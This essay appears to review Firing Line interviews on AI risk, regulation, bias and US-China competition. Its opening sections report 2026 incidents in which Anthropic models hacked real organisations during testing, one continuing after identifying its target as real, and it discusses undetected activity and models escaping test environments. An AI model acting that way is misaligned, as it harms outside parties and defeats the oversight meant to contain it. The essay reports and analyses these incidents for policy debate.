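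Schmidt could fairly reply that he was talking about a point nobody has reached, and that monitoring has increased as the danger has grown. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and outside evaluators now work inside the company. It also saw no sign that a model in the first three incidents was pursuing a goal of its own. That is less comforting than it sounds, because the January incident went unnoticed for seven months even without such a goal, and an AI that had one would have a reason to hide what it was doing.

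### Li on science fiction

Li dismissed talk of both extinction and utopia as hyperbole, telling Hoover that such things "hardly exist for any technology". Her example was fire, which could kill people when they discovered it but also changed how they ate and made them stronger.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious problem for this argument because they show that people can build something that threatens all of civilisation. Li, who studied physics at Princeton, came close to this example when Hoover mentioned Li's admiration for Einstein. She said people had already seen technology become harmful in warfare.

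Li's more important premise is that AI is a tool. In the PBS transcript she says that "machine values are human values". Schmidt's AGI would by definition be an exception, because it would choose its own goals. The evidence so far mostly supports Li, because the Anthropic models were doing what the test required. It also shows that a tool can be dangerous without having values of its own. In most cases the models wrongly treated their targets as part of a simulation, but one model identified the company it was attacking as real in all four of its runs and continued.

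Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing its development. They may be wrong. Cotra calls the science of this risk "nascent" and sees no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. This uncertainty supports Li's demand that policy rest on science, but it doesn't justify dismissing the danger as hyperbole, because that would require the same missing measurement.

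### Seat belts, medicines and the testing stage

Hoover asked Li what she would advise policymakers to do, and Li said they should start with applications. She said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already protects consumers but needs updating as AI becomes more important in food and medicine, and that self-driving cars need new rules on who is accountable. She recalled that cars caused more fatal accidents a hundred years ago than they do now, and that America did not shut down Ford or General Motors but "created seat belts and speed limits".

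These examples involve different kinds of regulation. Seat belts and speed limits came after people had died, which is tolerable when each accident is small enough to learn from. The FDA oversees a new drug's trials on human volunteers and has to approve the drug before it goes on sale, so one of Li's own examples has rules for the testing stage.

Hoover twice played a clip of JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". Asked how to balance innovation and safety, Li said governments should encourage "upstream" scientific research and add guardrails as the technology gets closer to consumers and small businesses. Her approach would give Vance much of what he wanted, and she did not criticise him.

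Hoover used a 1996 clip of John Barlow to argue that policymakers had been unprepared for the internet, and Li agreed that people must not be naive. But if lawmakers were late then, waiting until AI is close to consumers, as Li suggests, could make them late again. Schmidt had already given social media as his "current bad example" of unintended effects and said, "we need to get ahead of it."

In the 2026 incidents, the victims were not customers and the harm occurred during testing, so a rule that applied only to finished products would not have covered it. Anthropic wrote that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of."

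The European Union is now testing a division like Li's in practice. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks but exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, while lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing beyond the office's reach. Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it is unclear whether the law covers models that escape a test environment.

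Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Stanciuc also reports an opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

American policy in 2026 has relied more on voluntary commitments, with some direct intervention. Alongside Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), PBS linked to a report that Anthropic had disabled a new model after a White House security directive.

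Li could reasonably reply that she was defending curiosity-driven university research to Hoover, and that a company's tests of a commercial AI agent are different. Requiring the company to seal off its test environments would restrict how it runs tests without restricting what scientists may study. It would also suit these cases, because Anthropic thought its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But Li would have to change where the rules begin, so that they apply once a system can affect people outside the laboratory, whether or not anyone is selling it.

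### Public money for research

Hoover quoted Li's remark that AI is "too important to be owned by private industry alone" and asked what to do about it. Li compared American research to a relay race in which government and universities run the first leg, basic science, then pass the baton to industry, and eventually everyone benefits. She said universities now lack chips, rarely have the data and are losing talented people to companies. She thought this would hurt the companies too, since most of their talent comes from university programmes.

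Li did not say how much money she wanted or which programme should provide it. When Hoover asked whether basic science was at risk "in this environment", Li said she had been worried for almost ten years, an answer that avoided current politics.

The disputes over evidence in 2026 make Li's case stronger than it was on the programme. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company has an understandable reason to keep such information private, but a public laboratory could study the same risks and publish its findings. It would need powerful models and the chips to run them, though, and Li complained that universities don't have the chips.

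### Bias

Hoover asked both guests about AI that treats people unfairly. She told Schmidt that hiring software can discriminate against disabled people, and that algorithms used in bail decisions may perpetuate racial inequality. He was optimistic because "hundreds and hundreds of people" were working on such problems. He gave the same reason for not fearing runaway AI, but many people can work on a problem without solving it.

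Li explained that people choose the data, label it and design the algorithms, so a wider range of people would bring more knowledge of how a system will affect its users. Hoover had mentioned software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and studies in which self-driving cars were less likely to detect pedestrians with darker skin. A more varied team might well catch such errors earlier. It would help less with bail decisions, because an algorithm trained on records of unequal treatment can reproduce that treatment regardless of who writes the code.

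The pedestrian studies also complicate Schmidt's 2022 claim that AI vision is better than human vision. A car could detect people better than a driver on average and still be worse at detecting some of them. Li's preference for regulating uses of AI makes good sense, because a regulator can test a car, a hiring tool or a bail algorithm on different groups before anyone relies on it.

Hoover asked Li whether she was "swimming upstream" at a time of intense pressure to end diversity programmes. Li said students from every background should learn AI and have a say in it. She listed rural communities, inner cities and artists, and agreed when Hoover added immigrants.

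### What viewers did not hear

The broadcast introduced Li as a Stanford scientist whose "lab" teaches computers to see and create 3D worlds. It did not mention her company, World Labs, which works on the same technology. High Signal (2025), a podcast, had called World Labs her startup on 5 May, less than three weeks before the broadcast. *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI* (Ferriss, 2025) introduces her as the company's co-founder and chief executive and a former vice president at Google. Viewers could have used this information because light regulation of AI development might serve her company, though her case for university funding doesn't obviously do so.

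Hoover also did not mention that in 2024 Li publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. Li then helped lead the group behind California's 2025 report on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The group's draft, published two months before the broadcast, favoured more transparency from developers and outside assessment of their models, which is more than Li proposed on *Firing Line*. A question about the bill or the draft would have shown which rules for developers she could accept.

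Schmidt's broadcast includes almost nothing about what the law should require, but the longer podcast covers the tradeoffs of regulating new technologies, according to its description in Firing Line's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*.

He told Hoover that nobody, to his knowledge, was building killer robots, and that "we would be watching them very carefully" if they were. He probably meant the robots of films, since in another PBS interview about his book he said the new AI systems "are not killer robots". But by 2024 he was backing a company that developed AI-guided attack drones for Ukraine. Hoover interviewed him before this venture, so she could not ask about it. Whether such drones count as killer robots depends largely on whether a person still approves each target.

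## What do the guests say about competition with China?

Schmidt told Hoover in 2022 that the United States was ahead of China in AI, "but not by much". That still seems right in late 2026, when the best Chinese models available to download are a few months behind the best American ones on most measures. The politicians and officials who later came on the show to discuss China hardly mentioned AI. Li did discuss AI, but when Hoover asked about national advantage, she talked about values and harm to people.

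### Schmidt on the speed of war

Schmidt's judgement came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and he chaired. The commission reported in 2021. He told Hoover that the country needed to prepare for wars involving AI and had no doctrine for fighting or preventing them.

Schmidt said the problem is speed. American forces use the OODA loop, in which they observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Each round takes as long as people need to understand a situation and choose a response, while an opponent's software might need only seconds. Schmidt said this threatened all the doctrines that Kissinger and others developed in the 1950s, including containment, which means checking a rival's expansion, and mutually assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

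Faster weapons matter less to containment, which is a policy for decades, than to mutually assured destruction. But mutually assured destruction depends on being able to strike back after an attack, which a surviving submarine can do days later. The greater danger is probably a false alarm, in which a government believes it has only minutes to respond and either fires by mistake or leaves the decision to software.

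Schmidt did not trust software with that decision. He said the algorithms were not precise enough for anyone to know exactly what they would do, so people had to oversee them. But people slow the loop down. Hoover had asked which policies could prevent large-scale AI warfare, and Schmidt described this dilemma without proposing a solution.

### Two uses of a Kissinger clip

Hoover had introduced that question with a 1975 clip from the original series, in which Kissinger says that a world of nuclear superpowers requires "a more complicated foreign policy" than America had needed before. She presented the clip as being about preventing nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and recalled Schmidt saying that people are alive today because of the doctrine Kissinger and his colleagues pursued.

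Two years later, in Firing Line's *Matt Pottinger* (2024), Hoover played a longer cut of the Kissinger clip, this time as a discussion of Nixon's opening to China. In the extra sentence, Kissinger accepts "practical accommodations that preserve the peace" as long as they don't threaten vital interests. Pottinger called this defeatist and said that Soviet leaders took such reassurance for weakness and became more aggressive. But he was attacking détente, while Schmidt was crediting deterrence, which Pottinger also wants, so the two disagree less than this suggests.

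Pottinger said historians had found that war tends to come when two powers are nearly even, because it is unclear who is stronger, and that a gross imbalance favours peace. He was talking about military power in general. If the same is true of AI, a narrow lead such as Schmidt's "not by much" is dangerous, and America should try to widen it. Hoover raised the main objection, that a build-up could back Beijing into a corner and provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Pottinger's answer about balances of power explains why a large lead might be safe once a country has it, but not how to gain one safely.

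### American companies and Chinese surveillance

Hoover asked Schmidt what responsibility American companies bore if they had invested in AI in China and in the growth of its surveillance state. He said the surveillance violated human rights as Americans understand them, and it was "not okay for American firms to have helped there." He didn't name any firms or say what they should do about it.

He predicted that Chinese and American collaboration on advanced computer science would stop. He attributed this to China's desire to keep out liberal democratic information, as it had by banning YouTube, Google, Twitter and Facebook, rather than to American dislike of what China was doing. His explanation accounts for the banned websites but not for the American restrictions that followed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the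 start of the steady expansion of American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking to October 2022, five months after the broadcast.

### Gallagher, Pottinger and Coons

Three later interviews were about China but barely about AI. Two of them were Firing Line's *Mike Gallagher* (2023), with the then chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Firing Line's *Sen. Chris Coons* (2025), with a Democratic member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

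| Subject | Gallagher | Pottinger | Coons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing | Nothing | One mention, in a closing list of issues for families to discuss |
| Chips | Make more outside Taiwan | Taiwan makes about 93 percent of the most advanced | Nothing |
| TikTok | Force a sale to an American company | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supply chains | Depend less on China for medicines and weapon materials | Be able to produce weapons rapidly | Work with allies that have strong manufacturing |
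| Taiwan | Promise to defend it and arm it "to the teeth" | Deter an invasion through capability and will | Take China's 2027 readiness goal seriously |

Gallagher came closest to AI when he talked about TikTok, whose recommendation algorithm decides what users see. He worried less about the app tracking people's location than about Beijing adjusting the algorithm to influence an election. When Hoover asked Audrey Tang whether cutting Chinese ownership to 20 percent would be enough, Tang told Firing Line (2025, podcast version) that even a 1 percent stake can carry a veto. A forced sale would therefore help only if control moved with the shares. Tang would check where the service is hosted and have independent monitors watch its traffic to see who changes the algorithm. This is a better test than Gallagher's, though harder to write into a sale.

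Hoover asked Gallagher about the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan is safer because the world needs its chip factories. Making chips in America could weaken that protection. Gallagher wanted to make up for it by explicitly promising to defend Taiwan and delivering $19 billion of weapons that Washington had approved but not yet sent. He had not voted for the law that put more than $50 billion into American chipmaking, and he argued that without regulatory reform many of the new factories would open too late to matter if China invaded within five years.

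Pottinger used Taiwan's chips to explain why Americans should care about the island, citing the investor Ken Griffin's warning that a war there would mean an instant Great Depression. Neither he nor Gallagher mentioned that AI companies also depend on Taiwan's chip factories, and that a war would therefore delay AI development too.

Coons emphasized allies, saying that America and its democratic partners dwarf China's bloc if they act together, but that Trump's tariffs were driving them apart. His bipartisan DISRUPT Act calls for a strategy that treats China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as partners with one another rather than as separate problems. A podcast version runs 50 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons lays out how President Trump has weakened America abroad* (2025), but the highlights his office chose don't include AI either.

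### Li on DeepSeek and democratic values

In the PBS transcript, Hoover told Li that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had outperformed American models at a much lower cost, and asked whether it mattered where such advances were made. Li replied that what matters is "what values we care about". She said a society that believes in dignity, agency and liberty has to build technology that doesn't harm them.

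This doesn't quite answer the question, because where a company operates affects which values it can build in. DeepSeek's model, for example, would not discuss Tiananmen when Tang asked about it directly. Li's premise that machines have only the values people give them is therefore a reason to care which government those people answer to.

Hoover then read Li a statement in which Sam Altman told senators that he wanted "an American-led version of AI", built on freedom and transparency, to prevail over an authoritarian one. Asked whether she agreed, Li said she "absolutely" believed that democratic values were very important, but she said nothing about American leadership. The two are different, since an American company can build a system that harms people and a democracy elsewhere can build a good one.

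Finally, Hoover said that the Chinese military had reportedly begun using DeepSeek for non-combat tasks, and asked what concerned Li most. Li said she worried about AI harming people, about war and families torn apart, and about people AI might leave behind economically. She did not say whether a Chinese military lead would worry her more than an American one. Hoover didn't follow up, so viewers never learned whether Li would restrict China's access to chips or models.

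### What a narrow lead is supposed to justify

Schmidt wanted the United States to prepare quickly for AI in warfare. In a speech that Hoover played to Li, Vance treated winning as a reason to build AI without worrying much about safety. Gallagher preferred to restrict China. He was happy for farmers to sell it soybeans, but he wanted government action in industries that Beijing could use to put pressure on Americans. Li started with the harm that AI could do, whichever country built it.

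Restrictions on China can go together with caution, because if they widen the American lead, companies have more time to test their models before releasing them. Speed is harder to combine with caution, because every month of testing reduces an already small lead. But restrictions also make it harder to get Beijing to agree to limits on military AI. Solving Schmidt's problem of wars too fast for human judgement may require that kind of agreement, because one side cannot safely slow down alone.

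### Is the lead still small?

Schmidt gave no figure for the gap, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers one way to measure it. For each open (or open-weight) model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tang's remark in October 2025 that American companies made the best open models is therefore out of date.

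Hoover also exaggerated in her question about DeepSeek. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. It may have outperformed some American models, but not the best ones.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, even for the strongest open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

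All of these compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of China with America. Amazon's Ergo counts as open and is American, while a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. Laboratories in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models. The measured gap also depends on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days simply because 29 days passed. The scores don't measure how many chips a country has or how well its armed forces use AI, both of which mattered at least as much to Schmidt's commission.

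A dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the figures harder to interpret. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation is a standard technique, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, they may be better at following American models than at overtaking them, and a gap of a few months would understate the American lead.

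### The November 2026 chip rule

American policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. In January 2026 the government eased its controls, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them. But in May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China.

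A Chinese company could also rent American chips in another country's data centre. BIS (2026) says its November rule is meant to stop companies getting around existing restrictions this way. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to such companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than companies use to train the strongest models. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

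The rule would make little sense if Chinese companies had enough good chips of their own, so it supports Schmidt's view that America is ahead, at least in hardware. It is less clear whether controls preserve that lead. Chinese models are only months behind after four years of restrictions, but they might have caught up without the restrictions, which Chinese companies could get around through remote access. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so any effect on Chinese models is unlikely to show before 2027.
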